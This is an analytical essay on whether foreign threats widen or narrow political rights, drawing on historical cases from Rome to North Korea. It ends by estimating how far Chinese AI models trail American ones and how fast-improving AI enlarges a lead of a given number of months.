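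If soldiers won rights because armies needed them in huge numbers, it matters what created that need. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They give more weight to the railway than to the French Revolution, because from the nineteenth century railways let governments move and feed armies that had previously been too large to supply. They found little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point in how many men states mobilised, although historians often point to 1793, when France called up its whole population for the war effort.

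In the late twentieth century, armed forces became able to hit distant targets precisely, which made mass armies less useful. On this account, ordinary soldiers' bargaining power depended on a stage of military technology that was already ending before anyone built an autonomous weapon. AI that replaced soldiers altogether would reduce that power further.

American men lost that bargaining power when the draft ended in 1973, but nobody proposed taking away their vote. By then, courts, parties and the voters themselves protected the right to vote. People may need much less bargaining power to keep a right than to win it, at least where other institutions defend it.

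### Schools without democracy

Governments that expected to fight also wanted recruits who could read orders and felt loyal to the nation. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2014) studies primary school enrolment in 137 countries between 1830 and 2001. Its measure of rivalry comes from a historical catalogue of pairs of states whose leaders saw each other as competitors, enemies and possible military threats. It leaves out years of war, when money is short and records are poor.

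School enrolment tended to be higher when a country had a rival, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Ambitious governments might both build schools and provoke rivals, so the researchers also looked at rivalries the country had not chosen, those between its neighbours and other states. These also went with higher enrolment, and the estimated effect was larger.

Democracy did not explain the expansion. At the same level of threat, autocracies enrolled more children than democracies. Aghion and colleagues suggest that elected leaders may have less interest in schooling because its benefits take so long to appear and they expect to leave office sooner than autocrats. Rivalry did, however, raise enrolment more in democracies, while it raised military spending more in autocracies.

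Japan is their clearest case of schooling without democracy. American warships had forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and its new leaders feared that a European empire would take it over. In 1872 they made four years of elementary school compulsory. Angry taxpayers destroyed at least two thousand schools, mostly by burning them, but enrolment rose from 28 per cent of school-age children in 1873 to 98 per cent in 1910. Japan had no national parliament until 1890, and at first only about one person in a hundred could vote for it. Its leaders knew that educated subjects might cause trouble, but they thought it more dangerous to leave people uneducated.

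In France the army's defeat at Sedan won support for school reforms that an earlier minister had failed to pass. Jules Ferry, the education minister, abolished fees in public elementary schools in 1881 and made attendance compulsory the next year. France was by then a republic, so the effect of the defeat is harder to separate from that of democracy. French schools also taught children that their first duty was to defend the fatherland. Rulers in both countries needed their people's help, and they tried to get it partly by changing what the people wanted.

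The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. A country's enrolment changes slowly, so a hundred years of French records contain much less information than a hundred separate cases. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the observations by country, most of their results were no longer statistically significant. Japan's case does not depend on those statistics, and it is enough to show that a threatened government can school nearly all its children without giving their parents a vote.

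### The garrison state

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell thought total war would probably destroy democracy. In his 1941 article "The Garrison State", he warned of a world in which "specialists on violence" would be the most powerful group in each country. Bombers had made every civilian a target, and modern war made every worker part of the military effort, so soldiers in power would have to learn to manage a whole society. Lasswell expected them to rely on propaganda and compulsory labour, and to replace real elections with staged votes of approval. He still hoped people could avoid this future.

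Lasswell and the theorists of the conscripts' bargain agree that modern war requires everybody's effort, but disagree about whether a ruler has to grant rights in return. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people into uniform during the Second World War without giving them any say in government. It relied on coercion, patriotism, and fear of an invader who meant to enslave or kill much of the population. Ticchi and Vindigni would expect no democracy under so severe a threat, but in their model the elite still has to give people something in return for fighting.

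The United States did not become a garrison state during the Cold War, although it kept a large army and drafted men for most of the period. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argued in 2000 that Americans' old distrust of central government had limited taxes, conscription and industrial planning. If he is right, the country's political habits from before the Cold War mattered as much as the threat it faced.

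Douglas Gibler, who has perhaps done more than anyone to develop the case that danger narrows rights, gives the most weight to land borders. In *Outside-In* (2010), he argues that when a foreign state threatens a country, opposition politicians have strong reasons to support the leader, even in a dictatorship. The leader can use that support to reduce the number of "veto players", institutions whose consent the government needs before it can act. Karreth, Tir and Gibler use the same idea in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals* to explain why some democracies collapse. They argue that a threat to a country's territory concentrates authority in the executive and gives it a large land army, which together increase the leader's power at home.

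This is close to Hamilton's argument in *Federalist No. 8*. It also suggests another explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other. Gibler's *The Territorial Peace* argues that settled borders, rather than democracy, may keep the peace. Countries with settled borders have less to fight over, and they also have less need to centralise power, so they can become democratic. Pakistan, which has fought India over Kashmir and has been ruled by generals for long periods since independence, fits this account. India is a rare exception because it has kept its elected governments despite the same dispute.

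Gibler's work also challenges the idea that people demand a lot in return when their rulers need them. Gibler and Miller (2014), in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, argue that governments facing territorial threats enlarge their armies, and that most of the resources "come willingly from a public that seeks security." People who pay willingly have no reason to ask for anything in return. The medieval bargain depended on taxpayers being able to refuse, and people are much less likely to refuse when an army is massed on their border.

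In a 2009 review of research on war and liberal democracy, the American political scientist Ronald Krebs argued that both traditions were partly right, and that scholars should stop asking whether conflict is good or bad for democracy as a whole. A war can bring more people into political life while giving the executive more power and making it harder to dissent. This happened in the United States during the First World War. In 1918, President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to give women the vote as a war measure and also signed the Sedition Act, under which courts imprisoned people for criticising the war.

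### What threats do to democracies now

*Democracy as a Security Asset* (Merkel, 2026) is the most recent survey of the evidence. It covers about three decades of research and grades the strength of each finding. Katharina Merkel, an independent consultant, wrote it for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad. The foundation has an interest in the review's main conclusion, that democracy makes countries safer, but half of the review is about how insecurity damages democracy.

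According to Merkel, there is strong evidence that people who feel threatened become more willing to accept powerful leaders and limits on civil liberties. Much of it comes from experiments in which researchers vary how threatened people feel and then measure what they support. In one American study, views shifted most among people who did not normally favour authority, because those who did already held such views. But research in western Europe found that people could become more afraid of terrorism without any lasting increase in support for restrictive policies.

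She finds moderate evidence that threats lead governments to expand executive power. Elected governments mostly do this lawfully and in small steps, through emergency provisions and counterterrorism laws. Repeated use can make exceptional powers routine. Countries that suffer more terrorism, including democracies, tend to have worse human rights records. In countries where democracy declined, courts and other overseers often lost their independence early. Merkel also finds that large armed forces rarely endanger a democracy as long as civilians control them.

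Most of these studies concern terrorism, economic shocks or crises at home, and few measure rivalry between great powers. A terrorist attack frightens the public, which gives a government a reason to take more power, but it creates no need for a mass army, so citizens gain nothing new to bargain with. That may partly explain why recent findings are so much gloomier than those on the world wars.

### Egypt's emergency law

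Egypt shows how emergency powers can outlast the danger that justified them. When war with Israel broke out in June 1967, the government declared a state of emergency under a 1958 law. While it lasted, officials could detain people without charge, ban public meetings, censor newspapers and send civilians to special courts.

Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979, and President Anwar Sadat lifted the state of emergency in May 1980. The government declared a new one immediately after Islamist soldiers assassinated him in October 1981. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, had parliament renew it for almost thirty years, citing terrorism and later also drug trafficking. He promised in his 2005 election campaign to replace the emergency law, but had parliament extend it the next year. The emergency lapsed in May 2012, more than a year after mass protests forced Mubarak out.

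Egypt adopted its emergency powers because of the threat from Israel, but they lapsed only briefly after that threat ended, because they were also useful against Mubarak's opponents at home. On the question Hamilton left open, Egypt's experience suggests that the end of a foreign threat is not enough to make a government give up such powers, and that someone at home must be able to force it to.

The United States Congress was able to end the president's emergency powers, but it took decades. President Harry Truman proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. The fighting stopped in 1953, but later presidents kept the emergency in force, and Lyndon Johnson relied on it in 1968 to restrict American investment abroad. A Senate committee reported in 1973 that this emergency and three others were still in force and gave the president special powers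 under about 470 laws. In 1976 Congress passed an act that ended those powers two years later.

### Dictators with enemies inside and out

Dictators respond to foreign threats too, but a dictator who strengthens the state may also strengthen the people who could overthrow him, because efficient officials would be useful to a rival. Other members of the regime may also resist a stronger state, because the ruler could use it against them. *Danger all Along* (Åsblad 2022) argues that both fears are weaker where the dictator already shares power with a ruling party, a legislature or a military council. Such a regime also tends to last longer, so it has more reason to build a tax system instead of borrowing.

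Åsblad tested this on 117 countries under autocratic rule between 1960 and 2009. He measured the foreign threat to each country by the military spending of all its land neighbours. He measured how well the state could tax, administer and control its territory with an index of 24 indicators. For power-sharing, he used expert ratings, from one to seven, of how far other people and institutions could constrain the ruler.

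He estimates that when neighbours' military spending rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the index rose by about 0.42 under the most constrained dictators, which is roughly the gap between Nigeria and Rwanda in 2009. It rose by about 0.18 under the least constrained. He writes in his summary that only some dictators respond to a military build-up next door by building stronger states, but by these estimates the least constrained dictators responded too, though less than half as strongly.

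Two of Åsblad's examples show the difference. Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya almost alone, and the state grew weaker after about 1980 even though the country had recently fought both Chad and Egypt. In China, the party returned to collective leadership after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and by the mid-1980s the state was growing stronger. The statistical result is less secure than these examples suggest, because the difference between the two kinds of dictatorship was no longer statistically significant when Åsblad replaced the general ratings with a measure of constraints from legislatures alone.

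A state can also become stronger without becoming freer. South Africa under apartheid was among the regimes with the highest rating for power-sharing. White politicians constrained one another, but the black majority had no vote. Foreign threats may encourage a ruling group with good internal rules to govern more competently, and the group may use that competence to tax and police everyone else.

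### Which conditions decide the direction

The effect of a threat on political rights seems to depend first on the type of threat. A long war that a government could lose, but expects to win if its people try hard, gives those people bargaining power. An immediate threat to the homeland makes them rally behind the leader, and terrorism frightens them but doesn't make the government need them as soldiers. Ticchi and Vindigni's model and the history of France in the Hundred Years' War both suggest that an extreme threat is bad for political rights, even when the ruler needs everyone's help.

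Threats have widened political rights mainly when governments needed ordinary people to be reasonably willing participants. The strongest evidence is that suffrage reforms jumped when conscripts were actually fighting. But the need for mass participation does not guarantee wider rights, because a ruler may be able to secure it through schooling, propaganda or force. If armies need fewer people, leaders have less reason to share power, while a foreign threat still gives them a reason to centralise it.

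Existing institutions affect what people can win from a threatened government and whether it later gives up its emergency powers. American women could press the Senate for the vote in 1918, and Congress could end Truman's emergency. The Soviet Union's soldiers and Mubarak's opponents had no comparable institutions. If a government weakens the courts and the legislature while racing for a lead in AI, nobody may be able to restore them once the lead has made the country safe.

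## How do rulers behave when no rival can threaten them?

No state has been completely free of outside pressure, but some have gone for generations without an equal. Rome is an early example. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021) estimates that about 5.3 per cent of the Republic's population served in its armies in 225 BC, when Carthage was still a dangerous rival, compared with 0.6 per cent by about AD 100, when Rome dominated the Mediterranean. According to Roman tradition, the common people had won their own officials, the tribunes, in 494 BC by walking out of the city when it needed them as soldiers. In AD 14 the emperor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the popular assemblies to the Senate, and the historian Tacitus reports that the people only grumbled.

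The Roman writer Sallust blamed Rome's political decline on the destruction of Carthage in 146 BC, because he thought that fear of an enemy had kept Roman politics moderate. But the first emperor came to power more than a century later, after rival generals had fought civil wars with soldiers who depended on them for land and pay. The end of foreign danger may have made the Republic easier to overthrow, but overthrowing it still required commanders with loyal armies.

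### Unified China and divided Europe

After the western Roman Empire collapsed, nobody reunited it, whereas successive dynasties reunited China. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) reports that a single authority ruled China for 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300. The Stanford historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* that this division eventually made Europe rich and comparatively free. Once central control had gone, he told Stanford News (2019), rival political, military, economic and religious groups had to "fight, bargain and compromise".

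Division also let people move to a rival state. Scheidel writes that competing states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital" (quoted in a Cato Institute review). Merchants could choose between trade routes, which pushed down tolls. John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683 and wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* there. Christopher Columbus took his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. China's Ming dynasty sent huge fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, but the voyages stopped when the court lost interest, and its admirals had no other Chinese court to ask for support.

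Unified China did have enemies, however, and Ko and colleagues argue that it was unified largely because of one of them, the nomadic horsemen of the steppe. The nomads could raid the north and then retreat across grassland where no Chinese army could destroy them. A small state lacked the resources to defend itself against so severe a threat, so the regions of China had reason to combine. Europe faced weaker threats from several directions, which many separate states could handle at least as well as one large state could. In Ko and colleagues' statistical analysis, each extra nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run, and China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade on average.

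Chinese emperors therefore had good reason to fear defeat. They usually lacked a neighbour of similar size and culture that could attract their subjects, copy their inventions or embarrass them by governing better. The comparison with Europe is thus better evidence of how rulers behave when subjects can leave, when people can compare governments and when states must keep up with rivals, and it offers little evidence of how rulers behave when they cannot lose a war.

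Chinese rulers taxed more lightly than European ones despite this freedom. In 1750 China's government collected taxes worth 11.8 grams of silver per person, compared with a European average of 58 grams. These taxes equalled 6 per cent of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27 per cent in Europe. The highest taxes were in the Dutch Republic and England, where representative assemblies were strong. European states needed the money to fight one another, and China had fewer such wars to pay for. Sng has argued elsewhere that the emperor also kept taxes low because he could not supervise distant officials, who might take so much from the peasants that they revolted. Fear of revolt can restrain a ruler even without a foreign rival.

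Unity also prevented many smaller wars in China, but the country suffered terribly when the state collapsed. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, although all such figures are rough.

The nearest thing to a test within China came in the 1750s, when Qing armies destroyed the Dzungars, the last steppe power that could seriously threaten the dynasty. Taxes fell further, to 9.2 grams per person in 1780. Yet the Qianlong emperor did not relax his control over what people wrote. In the 1770s and 1780s his officials searched for seditious books and suppressed more than two thousand titles. In 1777 he had the scholar Wang Xihou executed over a dictionary that, among other offences, printed emperors' personal names in full. The Qing were Manchus ruling a Chinese majority, and they worried about loyalty at home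 whether or not they had enemies abroad. Safety did not make them more liberal, as Hamilton's reasoning might suggest it would. But earlier Qing emperors had also persecuted writers, so it is hard to attribute the repression to safety.

Other differences make it difficult to credit division alone for Europe's freedoms. China had one very large area of good farmland in the north, from which a state could dominate the rest of China, and Europe had nothing comparable. China's imperial examinations turned local elites into servants of the emperor, while Europe's popes had enough authority to defy kings. Scheidel replies that political division gave the popes much of this independence, since the Byzantine emperors controlled their own church. But Byzantium had dangerous enemies for most of its history and still developed no parliament, so external threats were evidently not enough without powerful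 domestic groups. Koyama, who finds Scheidel broadly persuasive, concedes that nobody can yet say how much political division mattered.

### Why rulers block useful inventions

Rulers sometimes refuse an invention even though they could usually tax the wealth it creates. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson explain this by a "political replacement effect", in which innovation erodes the advantages of being in power. Railways and factories, for example, bring people together in towns and create new fortunes, both of which help challengers.

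In their model, whether a ruler blocks or allows an innovation depends on how secure he is at home. In the table's invented example, a ruler who stays in power has an income of 100 if he blocked the innovation and 120 if he allowed it. The last column assumes that a backward country has a 30 per cent chance of being conquered, and that modernising removes this danger.

| Ruler's position at home | Chance of keeping power: block / allow | Expected income if he allows | Expected income if he blocks, no foreign threat | Expected income if he blocks, with foreign threat |
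|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to remove | 99% / 97% | 116 | 99 | 69 |
| Fairly secure, but vulnerable to change | 90% / 60% | 72 | 90 | 63 |
| Already facing strong competition | 40% / 38% | 46 | 40 | 28 |

A ruler whom nobody can remove has no reason to fear innovation, and one with strong competitors has little advantage left to protect. The ruler in the middle row has a large advantage that he may well lose, so he blocks the innovation if no foreign power threatens him. Once the chance of conquest passes 20 per cent, he does better to allow it. Being safe from foreign threats therefore makes the most difference to how rulers behave when they are almost, but not fully, secure at home.

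Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who held power from 1603, fits the middle row well. In 1635 the shogun banned his subjects from going abroad, on pain of death, and forbade the regional lords, some of whose families had fought his own, to build large ships. For two centuries no foreign power seriously threatened Japan, and the bans stayed. American warships arrived in July 1853, and the government lifted the ban on large ships within a few months. Its old fear of the lords proved justified when domains in the south-west bought foreign ships and guns and overthrew it in 1868.

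Foreign danger persuaded Tsar Alexander II to modernise Russia's economy, but he kept his absolute power. Acemoglu and Robinson count the country's landed aristocracy among the elites that blocked development in the nineteenth century, and the finance minister under the previous tsar, Nicholas I, opposed railways. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander freed the serfs, and the railway network grew from about 1,600 kilometres in 1860 to more than 20,000 in 1880.

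The government of a country far ahead in AI could suppress systems that helped its opponents organise, without worrying that a rival would benefit from the ones it gave up. It would hardly be hostile to technology in general, and could keep the systems that helped it rule.

### Would totalitarian rule last longer without rivals?

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan applies a similar idea to totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of life. He thinks their weak point is succession. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died because the new leaders did not want to continue as before. A regime could prevent this by choosing only true believers as successors and keeping them away from foreign ideas. But Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states that coexist with freer ones must either expose potential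 successors to "demoralizing outside influences" or fall dangerously behind. Without freer rivals, a regime could isolate its successors without falling behind, so Caplan considers movement towards a world government the great political danger.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that free rival states can overthrow a totalitarian regime by force, as they did in Germany, or undermine it by their example, as they did in the Soviet bloc. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also warns that people under a single world government would have nowhere else to go.

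Some historical examples support Caplan's argument about exposure. Alexander Yakovlev studied at Columbia University as an exchange student in 1958 and later spent ten years as Soviet ambassador to Canada. In the 1980s he became one of the main architects of Soviet liberalisation. Senior Chinese officials toured western Europe and Japan in 1978 and were shocked by how far China had fallen behind. They supported economic reform after they returned, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly of power and sent troops against protesters in 1989.

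Kim Jong Un, however, went to school in Switzerland and has still ruled North Korea much as his father did. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge fell in 1979 to an invasion by Vietnam, another communist dictatorship, so even a rival that isn't free can remove a totalitarian government.

Nobody can test Caplan's claim about a world with no free rivals, because no such world has existed. China's dynasties fell repeatedly, to rebels as well as invaders, which weakly suggests that the claim may be too pessimistic. Peasant rebels, for example, took Beijing in 1644 and ended Ming rule there before the Manchus arrived. However, a future government might be able to watch every village, which the Ming could not do.

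### North Korea and the late Soviet Union

A country that nuclear weapons protect from invasion may still have to compete with its rivals. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, and no country could have conquered it, but its leaders still thought they were in trouble. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that modern military power depended on computers. American children played with computers, he said, but the Soviet government dared not make them widely available. He said the country could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

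The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that such pressure did much to end the Cold War. Soviet growth had slowed since the 1970s, and the military took a far larger share of output than it did in the United States. Western firms were also spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet Union was outside those networks. Even many conservatives in Moscow agreed that the country had to cut the cost of its rivalry with the West.

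Economic pressure explains why Soviet leaders wanted change, but not why Mikhail Gorbachev allowed contested elections in 1989. Replying to Brooks and Wohlforth, the political scientist Robert English argues that different leaders could have responded with more discipline and repression, and that Gorbachev did not because of the ideas of his circle.

North Korea's regime competes in missiles and nuclear weapons but has chosen to fall behind in most other things. South Korea's central bank estimates that average income in the South is roughly thirty times that in the North. The North depends on China for nearly all its trade. Its weapons make it less likely that anyone will remove the government by force. But they cannot have created this system, since the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least several hundred thousand people, came years before the country's first nuclear test in 2006.

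North Korea's regime still worries that its people will compare their lives with those in the South. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing large quantities of South Korean films and broadcasts. Even a regime that is safe from invasion can need harsh measures to keep its people from seeing that a rival country is better off.

The Soviet and North Korean governments responded differently partly because Soviet leaders wanted to remain the equals of the United States, while the Kim family mainly needs to survive. As long as nuclear deterrence protects rulers from attack, they can choose how much to compete, and ambitious rulers will accept more pressure than cautious ones. A country with a commanding lead in AI could be ambitious without facing that pressure, because it would have nobody to catch up with.

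### How changes at the top affect other governments

Soviet decline also changed governments far beyond Moscow. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) and his later book *Aftershocks*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky finds that many smaller states have repeatedly changed their form of government soon after a great power suddenly rose or fell. His statistical tests link these shifts in power to waves of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century, even after allowing for conditions inside each country and imitation between neighbours.

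A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe after 1945. It can also offer money and trade, as the United States did through the Marshall Plan. Other countries may also copy what seems to work. Germany's recovery in the 1930s won admirers for fascism while the Depression was discrediting American democracy. Imitation is often shallow, though, and Gunitsky finds that democratic waves tend to recede partly or completely.

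Carles Boix, another political scientist, reaches a similar conclusion in *Democracy, Development and the International System*. Great powers back factions in weaker countries, and their support can decide which one wins. The share of liberal democracies was highest when democratic powers dominated, as after the Cold War, and lowest under the Holy Alliance, which conservative monarchies formed in 1815. In 1823, with the approval of those monarchies, a French army invaded Spain and restored King Ferdinand VII to absolute power.

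The end of the Cold War is a difficult case for Gunitsky. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, a discussion of his book, Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) ask whether he has reversed cause and effect. Kyle Lascurettes, one of the reviewers, notes that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s on the index of national power Gunitsky uses. Its steepest decline came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had begun to fall. Gunitsky is willing to grant that Soviet reforms caused the shock, but replies that the effect on other countries was much the same.

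Given that concession, his argument is more convincing for Bulgaria or Mongolia than for the Soviet Union. It also rests on only four shocks in one century, two of which were world wars. If the pattern holds for AI, the leading country's political system will matter a great deal to people in other countries, whatever happens to its own citizens.

### The United States after 1991

The Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal, which makes it the best modern test of what happens inside a dominant democracy. The limits on its government mostly held in the 1990s, though they should have weakened if rivals had been keeping them in place. This is roughly what Hamilton would have expected of a safe republic. Defence spending fell from about 5 per cent of national output in 1991 to about 3 per cent in 2000, and the armed forces shrank from two million people to 1.4 million. In 1995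 President Bill Clinton ordered that most secret documents become public automatically after 25 years. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he had to answer a private lawsuit while in office, and in 1998 the House of Representatives impeached him.

It was a mild test, because Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons, America's courts and elections were very old, and its government still needed taxpayers, officials and volunteers for its army. A newer democracy, or one whose government could manage without those people, might behave worse.

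Rivalry with the Soviet Union had pushed American government towards greater freedom in at least one respect. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because racial discrimination gave communists material for propaganda. Americans kept the ban on segregation after the Soviet Union collapsed and that pressure ended, just as they had kept the vote after the draft ended.

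US executive power expanded greatly after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress authorised military force within days, with one vote against. President George W. Bush's administration intercepted Americans' communications without warrants, held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay without trial and tortured some detainees. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration in several detention cases between 2004 and 2008, but many prisoners remained at Guantánamo for years.

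In his reply to Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky explains American behavior by both the constraints and the threats the country faced. After 1991 the United States faced few constraints abroad but also few threats, so it had little reason to use its freedom aggressively. After 2001 its leaders felt threatened but still faced few constraints, and they became much more willing to impose governments on other countries. No rival was strong enough to stop the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Dominance seems to have removed limits on what the government could do to foreigners sooner than it removed limits at home.

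The most direct attack on American elections came in January 2021, when supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat. His government had by then been describing China as a strategic competitor for three years, so the return of a serious rival did not prevent the attack. That same year Rachel Myrick, a political scientist, tested some commentators' idea that Americans turned on one another because they had lost a common enemy. She used congressional speeches, opinion polls and an experiment about the threat from China, and found little evidence that foreign threats bring the two parties together.

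## How large are today's national leads in AI, and how long do they last?

The United States makes the world's most capable AI models, and only China comes close. In his Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The size of the gap affects how much pressure each country puts on the other to keep up.

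### What the 2.7 per cent gap means

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rate each model, with a system like the one used for chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the lower rating.

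This percentage means very little, because such ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how the models compare. By the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time, which is a small advantage. But Arena measures which answers people like, and people can like two models' answers about equally even when only one of the models can finish a difficult programming task. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting models to the site.

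Other rankings have moved a lot within months. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap between the US and China at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A recent change in Artificial Analysis's method explains some of the difference, but American companies had also released much better models.

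### How many months behind is China?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on problems in hacking, programming, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested, and it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own tests had put the model only about two months behind. The two sets of results differ mainly because CAISI used some harder problems that it or others had kept private. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's overall ratings imply that if DeepSeek V4 Pro could solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI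 belongs to one of the two competing governments, but says it committed to its tests in advance rather than picking them by their results.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American developers made every model at the top of this index, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

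Estimates vary partly because people count the delay differently. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in August, and the best American models scored 148 in January and 153 in June. Counting from the weaker American model gives a delay of seven months, and counting from the stronger one gives two. Drawing a line between them suggests that American developers would have reached 150 in March, which gives five months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines, because counting from the weaker model overestimates the delay and counting from the stronger one underestimates it.

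Chinese developers usually match an American model in well under a year, but by then American developers have built better ones. The United States can therefore keep its lead for years even though it loses its monopoly on each ability within months.

### Open models and hacking skills

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers that make it work), so anyone can download and run it. Companies keep closed models on their own computers and sell access to them. The four-month estimate compares these two kinds of model, but it is easy to mistake for the general gap between the countries.

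The estimate compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. OpenAI and Google have published open models, while Alibaba, a Chinese company, has kept some of its strongest models closed. The method also favors open models, because Epoch counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better. Requiring the open model to score higher would raise the estimated delay to six months.

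Still, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so Epoch's data give some idea of the gap between the countries. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored about 159 on the index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored about 152. Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so this gap represents six to seven months of progress, which is close to CAISI's estimate.

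The other estimate is from the UK's AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for October of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These results cover only one skill and a few models. A country's best models might be more or less far behind in hacking than in chemistry or office work.

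All these estimates may be too low. Leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, so outsiders cannot test them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to those tests. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the companies that host Chinese models for these tests may run them badly.

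### Why the same delay can mean a bigger gap

If AI progress speeds up, a country can stay the same number of months behind the leader and still face a growing disadvantage. When capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). The figures in the table are only illustrative.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage, 4 months ahead | Leader's advantage, 8 months ahead |
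|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. In the table, the follower is assumed to speed up as much as the leader. If only the leader speeds up, the follower also falls more months behind. For example, two countries might both be doubling their capability every four months, with one four months ahead. If the leader then started doubling every month while the follower kept its pace, a year later the follower would be ten months behind and the leader would be about a thousand times as capable.

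Because AI is improving faster, a lead of the same number of months now means a larger gap in capability. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have improved by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, while models without this ability have improved by only 6. A seven-month lead equals about 8 points at the faster pace and 3.5 at the slower one.

It is hard to say what a sixteenfold advantage would mean in practice, because AI capability has no agreed unit. A model that can handle tasks sixteen times as long won't make an army sixteen times as strong. Still, the calculation shows that even a short delay could matter, and that forecasts of a decisive lead depend heavily on how fast AI progress becomes.

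Whether a follower can speed up too depends partly on copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. The technique could keep a follower close behind but is unlikely to put it ahead, and the leader can make it harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that the gap could grow to nine months if such defences work.

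### Chips, money and factories

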